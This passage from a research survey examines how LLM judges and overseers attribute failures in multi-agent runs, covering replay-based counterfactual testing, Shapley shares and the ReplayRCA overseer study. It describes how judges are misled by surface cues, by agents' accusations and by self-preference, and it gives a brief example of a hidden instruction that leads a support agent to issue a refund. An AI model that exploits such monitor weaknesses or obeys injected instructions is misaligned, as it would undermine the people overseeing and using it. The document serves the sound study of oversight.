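To find out whether judges used this cue, Xu and Gao had a language model write plausible reasoning for every step after the error. The reasoning then continued to step 30, the end of the run, while the error stayed at the same step. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and two small Qwen models. They also fine-tuned (further trained) the Qwen models on labeled ALFAgent runs and tested them on tasks outside the training set. They did this twice for each model.

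| Judge | Right step, original runs | Right step, reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and the 8B model without fine-tuning lost at most 9, about as much as the classifier that received each step alone and so had no information about where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to every step after the error, the fine-tuned judges lost between 1 and 59 points, but they lost none in the runs where the sentence was added before the error instead.

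Few of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to step 30, so the judges hadn't simply learned to choose the last step with reasoning. Most of their new wrong answers were at other steps after the error. A developer who chose a judge by its benchmark score would pick one of the fine-tuned ones, which could blame the wrong step whenever an agent kept reasoning after its mistake.

The judges without fine-tuning did use the agent's reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell to 15.1%. But rewording the reasoning at the faulty step, while keeping its meaning, had almost no effect on them. They also didn't depend on phrases that announce a problem. GPT-4.1 found the error in 8 of the 53 runs where the faulty step mentioned a repetitive loop or a lack of earlier actions to repeat, compared with 175 of the 257 other runs. This suggests that the judges responded to what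 the agent claimed, although the rewording test didn't change those claims.

Xu and Gao did not run these tests on the strongest recent models. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed the labeled step in about half the failed runs.

### Planted and natural failures

A classifier that recognizes planted errors may be much worse at finding mistakes that agents make on their own. Xu and Gao tested this on AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 planted and 55 natural failures. They compared GPT-4.1 with another classifier that read one step at a time.

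| Failures | Classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The tie depends on the mix of planted and natural failures, and GPT-4.1 would be ahead if more of them were natural. GPT-4.1 also found 46 of the 81 errors the classifier missed, so it must have used something besides the words the classifier had learned. Part of the difference between planted and natural failures may come from the type of task, because all the coding failures were planted.

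The scoring rule can also hide a difference between a model and a simple program. On Aegis, a benchmark where several agents can be at fault in one conversation, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit, and a program that blamed every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the program.

### Always blaming the last step

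A rule can sometimes score well without reading any text. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always blamed the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing the task or handed the customer over to a human. No action had made success impossible, so Naagarajan and Streif labeled the step where the agent gave up. The rule succeeds because of this convention, which usually puts the label at or near the end.

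They also used replay to look for steps that had made success impossible. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Only 66 of one model's 596 failed runs had such a step. On runs with such a step, the best rule based on position alone did about as well as random guessing. *PIVOT* (2026) also suggests that errors rarely become irrecoverable at the last step. This happened in only two of the 20 travel-planning failures that could be located by resuming the run from earlier steps.

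The accuracy of guessing the last step varies widely between benchmarks. This guess is correct in only 12% of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When. On the text runs of Who&When Pro, Xu and Gao chose either the last or the second-to-last step for each agent system. This rule was correct in 51.4% of runs overall, but in only 2 of the 311 ALFAgent runs. A judge's score therefore means little unless researchers also report such a rule's accuracy on the same runs.

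A low score can also be misleading. GPT-4o did worse than the last-step rule on all three sets of customer-service runs, partly because it tended to name an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. Much of another judge's apparent failure on these runs came from using a different criterion for which step to blame. When Naagarajan and Streif told that judge, Mistral-Small-24B, to name the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

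### Finding a mistake and working out its effects

Xu and Gao's results show that the judges without fine-tuning did not choose the step where ALFAgent's reasoning stopped merely because it stopped there. The results don't show that these judges simulated what would have happened without the error. A judge can find the false claim about the book by comparing steps 7 and 8, but that comparison doesn't show whether the agent would have found the book if it had kept looking.

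On Who&When Pro, a judge can answer correctly by finding the planted mistake, without considering its effects. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes of models' hidden states often identified the labeled step when the models' own answers did not. But a probe could also succeed by detecting a mistake, or a cue that goes with one, without any information about the mistake's consequences.

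### A test with the same visible error

A better test would keep the visible error the same and change only whether a later step repairs it. In the earlier bridge example, the search agent reports the opening year as 1936 instead of 1926, and the correct answer is 84 years. Suppose the record also includes a web page with the right year. In both versions below, the team answers 74 years.

| Step | Error not repaired | Error repaired |
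|---|---|---|
| 3, search agent | Reports that the bridge opened in 1936 | Same text |
| 5, checking agent | Confirms that the bridge closed in 2010 | Corrects the opening year to 1926 |
| 7, calculating agent | Subtracts the years and gets 74 | Same text |
| Decisive error if the same agents carry on | Step 3 | Step 7 |

When the error isn't repaired, the calculating agent subtracts correctly from the wrong year, whereas after a repair it has the right year but subtracts incorrectly. Steps 3 and 7 have the same text and position in both versions, so neither a classifier that reads each step alone nor a judge that always names the first mistake can judge both versions correctly. Researchers should also include runs in which an agent announces a correction that nobody uses, so that a judge can't pass by treating every announced correction as a repair.

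Even so, a judge could pass the test by following which year the team used, without simulating a different run. A test of whether it considers alternatives needs a repair that could have happened but didn't. Suppose that in the market report case a coordinating agent sends out the report before B has checked it. B's instructions are to compare every figure with the attached accounts, which are for the right year in one version and the year before in the other. The agents do the same things in both versions, but waiting for B would probably have saved the client's money only if B had the right accounts.

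Researchers could ask the judge how responsible the coordinator is. In a separate query, like the one proposed for the box-lifting task, they could ask whether the client would have received the right figure if the coordinator had waited. A judge that bases responsibility on what would have happened should hold the coordinator more responsible when B had the right accounts. People could rate the same pairs for comparison.

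The researchers would also need to check their assumptions about B, since B might notice that it has the wrong accounts and ask for the right ones. To test this, they could restore the run to the moment before the report went out and have B do the check several times. This is possible for many recorded runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 software-engineering runs replayed exactly and the rest did not, mainly because their commands printed unpredictable values such as random tokens.

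Pairs written for the test could contain new surface cues, so researchers would do best to build some from real runs. Agents sometimes repair their own mistakes. In an example from *When to Intervene?* (2026), an agent filling in a travel form selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and later recovers without help. Researchers could restart copies of a run like this from just after the mistake, prevent the repair in one, and compare the judge's verdicts on the copies that fail.

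## Testing blame by running the alternative

Developers can often test what would have happened if an AI agent had acted differently, whereas nobody could rerun the London siege to find out whether a telephone call would have ended it. If the software saved the state of the run at each step, developers can go back to a suspected mistake, correct it and see whether the run now succeeds. This method, called replay, lets them observe an alternative that they would otherwise have to imagine. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank replay as stronger evidence of what a step contributed than signs of progress during the run or records of which information the agent used.

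### Replay step by step

In the bridge example, the search agent gives the wrong opening year at step 3 and the calculating agent makes an unrelated slip at step 7. To test step 3, a developer would:

1. Restore the run to the moment before step 3, including files, open web pages and the messages each agent had seen.
2. Replace the search agent's message with one that gives the right year, 1926.
3. Let the agents carry on by themselves, so that the calculating agent does its sum afresh.
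4. Record whether the final answer is right.
5. Repeat this many times, and also rerun the same steps with the wrong year left in place.

One rerun isn't enough, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. If 2 of 10 corrected runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. If 20 of 100 succeed, the range narrows to 13% to 29%.

The uncorrected reruns are necessary because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without a correction. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one of a chatbot's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the rest of the conversation. In 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one edit improved the result. But the researchers tried about six edits per conversation, so some would have helped by luck. For one model, they also replayed a subset of conversations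 without edits, and the edited versions still did better on average.

### A run as a causal model

A developer who doesn't know the correct action can ask the agent to choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this as its basic operation. It treats a run as a structural causal model, which states how each variable in a system depends on earlier ones. Each action is a random draw that depends on everything before it, and a scoring rule gives the finished run a value between 0 and 1.

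A developer can resample an action, force a particular one, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier messages, or switch to a different language model from that step on.

Regenerating one action also regenerates every action after it, so a step can appear to have caused an outcome when it didn't. Suppose a customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and the agent obeys. The table shows invented results for 100 reruns from each step.

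| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 40 |
| 2. Decide to give a refund | 40 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100 |
| 4. Write a polite confirmation | 100 |

Redrawing step 1 prevents many refunds only because the agent then makes a new decision at step 2. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. Here that is step 2, after which the agent only carries out its decision.

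This rule can disagree with the definition of a decisive error, which picks the earliest step whose correction would save the run. Suppose that in the market report case B approves the report without opening the accounts, but would have opened them in half of all reruns. The decisive error is A's typing mistake, but the point of commitment is B's approval, because B was the last agent who might have caught the mistake.

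Redrawing also misses mistakes that an agent makes every time. If B doesn't open the accounts in any rerun, redrawing B's step changes nothing, so the method assigns that step no effect, even though B may be the least reliable agent in the team. To detect such a mistake, the developer has to force B to take a different action.

### Dividing responsibility between steps

Testing one step at a time also works badly when two mistakes combine. Suppose the agent doing the calculation repeats its mistake in 80% of continuations unless someone corrects it.

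| Steps corrected | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Step 3 only | .2 |
| Step 7 only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total improvement among the corrections. Each correction's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of making the corrections. Correcting step 3 first adds .2, and correcting step 7 then adds .8. Correcting step 7 first adds nothing, and correcting step 3 then adds 1.

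Share of step 3 = (.2 + 1) / 2 = .6

Share of step 7 = (.8 + 0) / 2 = .4

Chockler and Halpern's measure gave each agent 1/2 because it counts changes and doesn't account for how likely the slip is to recur. If the slip recurs with probability r, the Shapley shares are 1 − r/2 for step 3 and r/2 for step 7, so the two methods agree only when the slip always recurs. At r = 0.3, the Shapley shares would be 0.85 and 0.15.

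Shah's own estimator redraws some steps instead of correcting them, keeps the others exactly as they were, and measures how often the run fails. Suppose the search agent would get the year wrong in half of all redraws. Keeping either mistake guarantees failure, and redrawing both steps gives success only 10% of the time (.5 × .2). Each step then gets a share of .05. The shares are small because this team would usually have failed anyway, so the failure depended little on bad luck at these two steps. A developer deciding what to repair needs the earlier shares of .6 and .4 instead.

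A run with ten steps has 1,024 combinations of kept and redrawn steps, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders. In an artificial process that failed only when two particular steps both went wrong, those steps received estimated shares of .44 and .45, and a third, irrelevant step received almost nothing. The shares added up to .909, close to the correct total of .91. In a second artificial process, the commitment rule correctly found a single crucial step. These tests show that the calculations work, but Shah did not check the method against real failures with known causes.

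### Corrections in real failures

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replay to label failed runs without human experts. A language model given the right answer wrote a small correction for each step in turn, and the researchers reran the rest of the run. They labeled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error. They also planted errors in successful runs and collected more than 2,000 labeled failures in total.

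They then trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to name the faulty step from the record alone. Without access to the right answer, it named the labeled step in 37.3% of the short runs in Who&When and 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 5.6% and 3.5% before training. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, reached 38.8% and 19.0%. Feedback from the trained model improved the performance of several agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. However, the trained model doesn't replay runs, so it may have learned surface cues that correlate with the labels.

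Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, gave each step a responsibility score of 1 if any of three replacements turned the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. They found a repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%):

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% |
| Programming | 488 | 41.2% |
| Web search | 146 | 21.9% |
| Medical web search | 335 | 44.5% |

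Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected programs, but for the two search tasks a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Many of these repairs therefore rest on a prediction, which is weaker evidence than an actual rerun. They checked 30 repairs from each search task by hand and rejected roughly one in ten.

The prompt for writing repairs also included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on web search and 6 on medical search. Some repairs may have worked by giving the agent information it didn't have. AgenTracer has the same weakness. A model that knows when the bridge opened could include the year in its correction of a harmless earlier step, and that step would then look like the decisive error.

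A successful repair doesn't require finding the cause of the failure. When models simply revised their own programs, they fixed 80.3% of their programming failures, about twice CausalFlow's rate, although they usually changed much more of the program.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of what went wrong in runs of Magentic-One. They first split each run into separate attempts, because agents often abandon one plan and start another. A language model then proposed what went wrong in each attempt. To test an explanation, they restored a saved state, edited a plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent, and ran the edited version three times. An explanation counts as confirmed if at least two reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly follow the edited instruction but get no closer to the answer. If they don't follow the instruction, the result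 is usually inconclusive.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful reruns | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA runs from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On mathematics problems with a different agent system, 49.0% of reruns succeeded. The refuted explanations are especially useful because a judge that only reads the record could not discover that they were wrong. In one case, the model blamed a browsing agent for failing to find a file. The researchers told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, and the run failed again.

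Ma and colleagues compared their edits with two methods that revise the final answer. Neither method repaired any of 26 failed runs. This comparison doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded from the same restored state without any edit.

They also reviewed 29 of the expert labels in Who&When and considered 14 uncertain, often because the run contained several attempts with different mistakes. GPT-5 chose the labeled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Low scores on that benchmark are therefore partly due to uncertain labels.

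The three methods can give different results for the same step. Suppose correcting step 3 turns the failed run into a success 20% of the time, as in the bridge example.

| Method | Requirement | Chance that step 3 meets it |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | The only rerun succeeds | 20% |
| CausalFlow | At least one of three succeeds | 49% |
| DoVer | At least two of three succeed | 10% |

Reporting the success rate itself, with its uncertainty, would avoid this problem.

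### Where an error starts and where it spreads

Even a perfect replay may single out several steps for one mistake. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent assumes at step 5 that a network parameter is 40, without checking the configuration, which says 42. The agent uses 40 in a calculation at step 12 and gives the user a wrong result at step 20. Changing 40 to 42 at step 12 could correct the result just as well as changing it at step 5. Replay measures dependence, and the result depends on both steps. To find where the error began, someone has to trace the number back through the run, which is closer to Hall's idea of production.

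SIRCA has a language model classify each suspicious step as the origin of the error, a place where it spread or the place where it became visible. The model also proposes repairs and judges whether they would be enough. SIRCA then estimates how much of the error's path they would block, without rerunning anything. Across five language models, it found the labeled step in an average of 44.0% of the short runs in Who&When and 26.9% of the Magentic-One runs.

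Jiang and colleagues argue that other methods often confuse the origin with a neighboring step. When answers one step before or after the labeled step also counted as correct, the other methods gained an average of 22.4 percentage points on the short runs, and SIRCA gained 12.4. This fits their argument, but miscounted steps would produce the same pattern.

### Giving a language model a simulator

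A language model can use a simulator to find out what effect a change would have, instead of predicting it. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built such a system for simulated traffic, partly because research suggests that people explain events by simulating alternatives. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, the language model can remove another vehicle, as Gerstenberg's model removes a ball, or make it behave differently, and the simulator shows what would have happened. After up to ten rounds, the language model writes an explanation. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 explained that the car had moved to avoid vehicle 1, citing a simulation in which removing vehicle 1 made the lane change unnecessary.

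The researchers tested five language models on ten traffic scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated the correctness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Access to the simulator raised the average rating for all five models, by between 0.23 and 0.64 points. Part of this improvement may come from selection, because the researchers scored the explanations from every round with the simulator and reported the best one, whereas each model had only one chance without it. Explanations from four of the five models also helped Claude predict where the car was going, but explanations from three made its predictions of the car's next action worse.

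Separate software runs the alternatives, as in *CrashAgent*, but the results suggest a practical way to base a model's explanation on something it has tested.

### Whether the restored run is the same run

Researchers can reset a traffic simulator to exactly the same moment, but they often can't do this with an agent's environment. They can't undo an email the agent sent, and a website may have changed since the original run. Even when everything happens on one computer, a saved state can be incomplete.

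Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, support replay but object that researchers rarely check whether it reproduces the original run. They tested whether it does on tasks in which tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the language model with a fixed program so that the model could not cause any differences. They then saved 24 states, restored each one and compared what followed with the original run.

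| What they restored | Runs that diverged, 5% tool failures | Runs that diverged, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| An identical snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The snapshot and the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The computer used a stream of random numbers to determine when a tool would fail, but the snapshot didn't record the computer's position in that stream. Comparing several restored copies with one another would not have exposed the problem, because five copies agreed in all 24 states, even where they differed from the original run. The five copies therefore amounted to a single independent sample.

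It is unclear how much this matters for deciding what caused a failure. The final grade never changed in these tests, because the program kept trying until its tools worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a language model does. Methods that average over many reruns need the restored agents to succeed about as often as the originals would have from the same point, so they don't need an exact copy of the original run.

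Before using replay to test a correction, researchers have to check whether a run restored without edits matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose this comparison, and they found no such measurement in the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro. Exact replay may be impossible with a language model on someone else's servers. In a small test, they sent such a model identical requests with the same random seed, and none of the four answers they could compare matched the original.

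### What counts as a fair alternative

Even if replay worked perfectly, someone would still have to choose what to put in place of the suspected mistake. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which the coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on something that wasn't on the page. Instead of reporting the problem, the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. Either a better instruction or a report of the problem might have saved the run. DoVer edits only the coordinator's plans and instructions, so all its successful repairs change what the coordinator does, even when the browsing agent was also at fault.

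Replay does not protect against hindsight either, especially when the model writing the correction has seen the answer. If every page available to the search agent gave 1936 as the opening year, changing its answer to 1926 would help the team, but blaming the agent for trusting its sources would be unfair.

A fairer test would have other capable models take over just before step 3, with only the information the search agent had. If nine out of ten found the right year, the search agent did worse than it reasonably could have. If only one did, the task was hard or the sources were misleading. This resembles the legal question of what a reasonable person would have done. But the other models might have the same bad habit, such as never looking for a second source, and the developer would still have to decide whether to expect more of them.

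Replay also can't establish which agent had a duty to check. In the market report case, it might show that a check by B would have saved the money as often as a check by some other agent with access to the accounts. A developer can learn whose job it was from the agents' instructions.

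## Models as overseers of other agents

Researchers can use replay to test a judge as well as an agent. They carry out the correction the judge proposes and see whether the run succeeds, instead of comparing the judge's answer with a label. Canale and Soulis (2026) tested 13 language models this way in *ReplayRCA*, then had four of them and one other model oversee agents at work.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its result

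The agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer. In one kind of task, an agent compensates a customer for late deliveries. It must find the current policy among outdated ones, subtract earlier refunds and avoid confusing two customers with the same name. A program then checks every refund, cancellation, stock change and required email against the correct result.

Canale and Soulis selected 62 repeatable failures. The agent had failed the task in at least two of three fresh attempts, and it succeeded at most 20% of the time when they restarted it without a correction just before its first irreversible action. A judge read the whole run, which averaged 66 steps, and learned that the run had failed but not why. It then chose one step and one action to replace what the agent had done there. The researchers restored the run, carried out the new action and let the same agent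 continue, five times in all. They did the same with the agent's original action and compared the two:

Causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Without the subtraction, lucky second tries would inflate the scores. When the researchers replayed the original action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They also deleted explanations and comments from the new action so the judge couldn't pass advice to the agent.

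In one run, the agent failed only because its email to the customer was incomplete. Nine of the 13 judges replaced the email. With seven of the new emails, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the last refund, one step before the email, and the agent then failed every time. With the original refund, the agent had succeeded three times out of five, so this correction scored −60 points.

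The table shows each model's average score, and how often it chose the same step as most of the other models.

| Model | Causal repair, points | Chose the most common step |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | +51.3 | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +48.4 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | 84% |
| GLM 5.3 | +45.2 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +42.9 | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | 87% |
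| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +42.3 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +38.4 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | 68% |

None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. In five of the failures, no model's correction ever worked. A single action can't repair several independent mistakes, and the average score was only +13.4 on runs where the checking program had found three or more kinds of error.

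Across the 13 models, agreeing with the others about the faulty step was only weakly related to repairing it, with a rank correlation of .43. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the others most often but came eighth in repair. The weak correlation is partly due to noise, since when Canale and Soulis ranked the models on two random halves of the failures, the two rankings correlated at only .47 on average. The choice of step still seems to matter within a run, since corrections at the most commonly chosen step scored +48.1 on average and corrections elsewhere +30.5. But a judge can pick the right step and then propose the wrong action, which a label for the step wouldn't show.

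The shortcut of always choosing the last step scores well on some benchmarks but did badly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +28.1 when it had to choose the last step and +45.2 when it could choose any step.

### Intervening before the damage

In the other part of the study, an overseer read the run so far before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and could let the agent proceed or replace the action. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end. Canale and Soulis used 87 runs, made up of the same 62 failures and 25 successes.

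| Model | Repair after the fact | Repair live | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Interventions in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | +43.5 | 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 62 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was 14.5 points better at explaining failures than at preventing them. The other three models tested in both roles showed no detectable gap. All five overseers intervened in nearly every run that was going to fail and in few of the others, so their main difficulty was choosing a correction that worked. They might have identified failing runs by recognizing the weaker agents' style, since three weaker agents produced all the failures and a stronger one produced 18 of the 25 successes. However, the overseers raised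 false alarms on only 8% of the weaker agents' successes, compared with 18% of the stronger agent's.

In 81% of the failing runs, Sol's live intervention made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, instead of correcting the action the agent was about to take. The other overseers did this 41% to 48% of the time. Sol also tended to intervene earlier, which left the agent time to make the same mistake later. Having fewer steps to choose from doesn't explain Sol's problem, because about 90% of its corrections after the fact were at steps where it could also have intervened live. A judge that knows a run has failed can look for the mistake that caused the failure, while an overseer has to decide whether each action is a mistake at all.

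These results come from one simulated office and from small, inexpensive agents, and one model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis tried to collect more failures from the stronger agent, but 210 attempts produced none that met their criteria. The models also didn't reason equally hard. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from +32.3 to +47.4 at that setting, so the table is a poor guide to which company's models are best. The agents made honest mistakes, and an overseer might do worse with an agent that hid what it was doing.

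### From human blame to unreliable oversight

The differences between people and language models suggest a broader worry about oversight:

1. People assign blame by simulating what would have happened otherwise.
2. Language models give more weight than people do to what each agent actually did.
3. Overseers need to know what would have happened otherwise.
4. Language models that oversee agents will therefore often blame the wrong one.

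When people assign blame, they use information about what would have happened otherwise, although they also consider intentions and norms. It is less certain that they get this information by simulation. The argument doesn't depend on how people assign blame, because a model that neglects the alternatives will make mistakes if overseers need to know them.

The evidence that models favor actual contributions comes mainly from the box-lifting experiments, in which older models answered without reasoning and most of their blame ratings followed force. The models in *ReplayRCA* are much newer, could reason before answering and knew that someone would test their correction. When asked for a correction, they often found one that worked, but they might ignore such changes when asked only who is to blame. Finding a correction also doesn't prove that they simulated the rest of the run, since a model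 might replace an incomplete email simply because it is incomplete. Each run had only one agent, so the study doesn't show how these models would divide blame among several.

An overseer has to consider what would happen otherwise for some tasks but not others. It can stop an agent from emailing customer records to a stranger using only a rule that forbids this. But to choose a correction, it has to predict what the agent will do next, and the overseers in *ReplayRCA* often got this prediction wrong.

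The box-lifting result is also hard to apply to trajectories because its prompt gives each contestant's force as a number, and nothing in a trajectory corresponds to that number. One agent may write fifty harmless messages while another ruins the result with a single wrong digit. Developers can also add instructions that the box-lifting question left out. Luo and colleagues tell their judge to assess each action by the information available at that step, and Deng and colleagues have theirs consider whether a correct action was feasible.

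The argument most clearly predicts that judges will overlook an agent that could have helped but did nothing. *ReplayRCA* offers a little evidence against this prediction. On runs that failed because one action was missing at the end, judges that chose the final step repaired the failure 90% of the time. But in those runs the agent had left its own task unfinished. The paired runs proposed earlier, in which B has either the right accounts or the wrong ones, would be a better test.

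The argument is therefore a reason to test overseers on such cases, but only a weak reason to expect them to fail. Models do misplace blame when they read agents' records, but the best evidence suggests a different cause.

### Repeating someone else's accusation

When agents from different companies work together, nobody may have the complete record, so an investigator has to rely on the agents' own reports, which may name a culprit. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) studied this with a simulated supply chain of six steps, each handled by one agent. He planted a fault at one of the first five steps, either a contradictory quantity or a missing record. Agents that noticed a problem reported what they had seen and which step they suspected. A separate language model, the auditor, then read the reports and named the step where the fault had entered.

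Arslan gave the auditor the same reports with and without the line that named a suspect. In many cases, no agent had suspected the right step, and the table shows how often three auditors found it in those cases.

| Auditor | GPT-4.1 Mini agents, suspect named | GPT-4.1 Mini agents, line removed | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, suspect named | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, line removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
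| Qwen3-30B | 4.1% | 45.2% | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 28.1% | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.5% | 52.5% | 46.0% | 76.5% |

Random guessing among the five steps would be right 20% of the time. The Qwen auditor reached 60.3% on the first group of cases when it read the original documents instead of the reports, so it could find the fault. When it read the reports, it repeated the agents' suspicion.

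But removing the line lowered the Qwen auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% when the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had suspected the right step. In a second simulation, about software delivery, removing a wrong suspicion helped even more than in the first, and removing a right one did not clearly lower accuracy.

The Qwen auditor almost never accused anyone on its own. In 7,996 cases with no fault and no alarm from any agent, it accused nobody. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor accused an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with the GPT agents and 62.6% with the Claude agents.

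In the market report case, suppose the coordinating agent says that B neglected the check, when B had no access to the accounts. An auditor that trusted this claim would blame B. Even an auditor good at working out what would have happened otherwise would make this mistake if it never checked whether B had access.

False hints about an agent's performance can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a hint that the agent had done badly overturned more correct verdicts than a hint that it had done well on four of five sets of tasks. For database tasks, the figures were 61% and 34%. Without such hints, judges are often too lenient. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, two-thirds of the judges' errors were cases where they accepted an unfinished task as a success. Those judges relied more on the agent's own account than on screenshots.

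A model's role can also change its verdict. For *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 deliberately ambiguous failures with GPT-5.1's help and had models explain each one twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. In 100 failures involving two agents, GPT-5.1 changed its answer 26 times. In 23 of these, as the agent it blamed outside circumstances, and as the reviewer it blamed the agent. In 100 failures involving a human user, it blamed the agent in both roles 94 times and changed its answer six times. Since the cases had no right answer, the results show inconsistency rather than error, but they are a good reason not to rely on an agent's review of its own failure.

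Arslan's agents also seemed biased in their own favor at first, because they were worse at tracing faults to their own company than to other companies. The difference disappeared once Arslan accounted for each agent's distance from the fault.

### Judges and their own model family

Studies of agent runs have so far found little sign that judges are lenient toward agents built on their own model or on another model from the same family. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had GPT-OSS and Qwen models look for errors at each step of customer-service and coding runs, and found no significant favoritism. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, studied agents that operate phones. A Qwen judge wrongly accepted failed runs from its own family 8.8 percentage points less often than other failed runs, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear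 difference. In *ReplayRCA*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acting as an overseer, intervened in all 41 of the failures it had produced.

Studies in which models rate answers or conversations do find favoritism. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of four judges favored its own family's handling of customer complaints, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, judges were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favored their own answers when applying specific criteria, even when they reasoned for longer. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judged the same action more leniently when the conversation presented it as their own, especially when the action was harmful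 or the code was wrong.

None of these studies had a judge choose between two agents in the same run when one came from the judge's own model family. Researchers could test this by setting up a team in which two agents each make a serious mistake, and having each model family play each part.

### What the verdict is for

Whether a model should judge as people do depends on what happens after the verdict. Suppose that in the market report case another agent, D, has the accounts and is idle, but nobody has asked it to check anything. A check by D would have saved the client's money, just as a check by B would have.

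| Purpose | Idle agent D | B's missed check | Standard for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the run | Have D check the report | Have B check the report | The corrected run succeeds |
| Change a component | Consider giving D the job | Find out why B didn't check | Similar failures become rarer |
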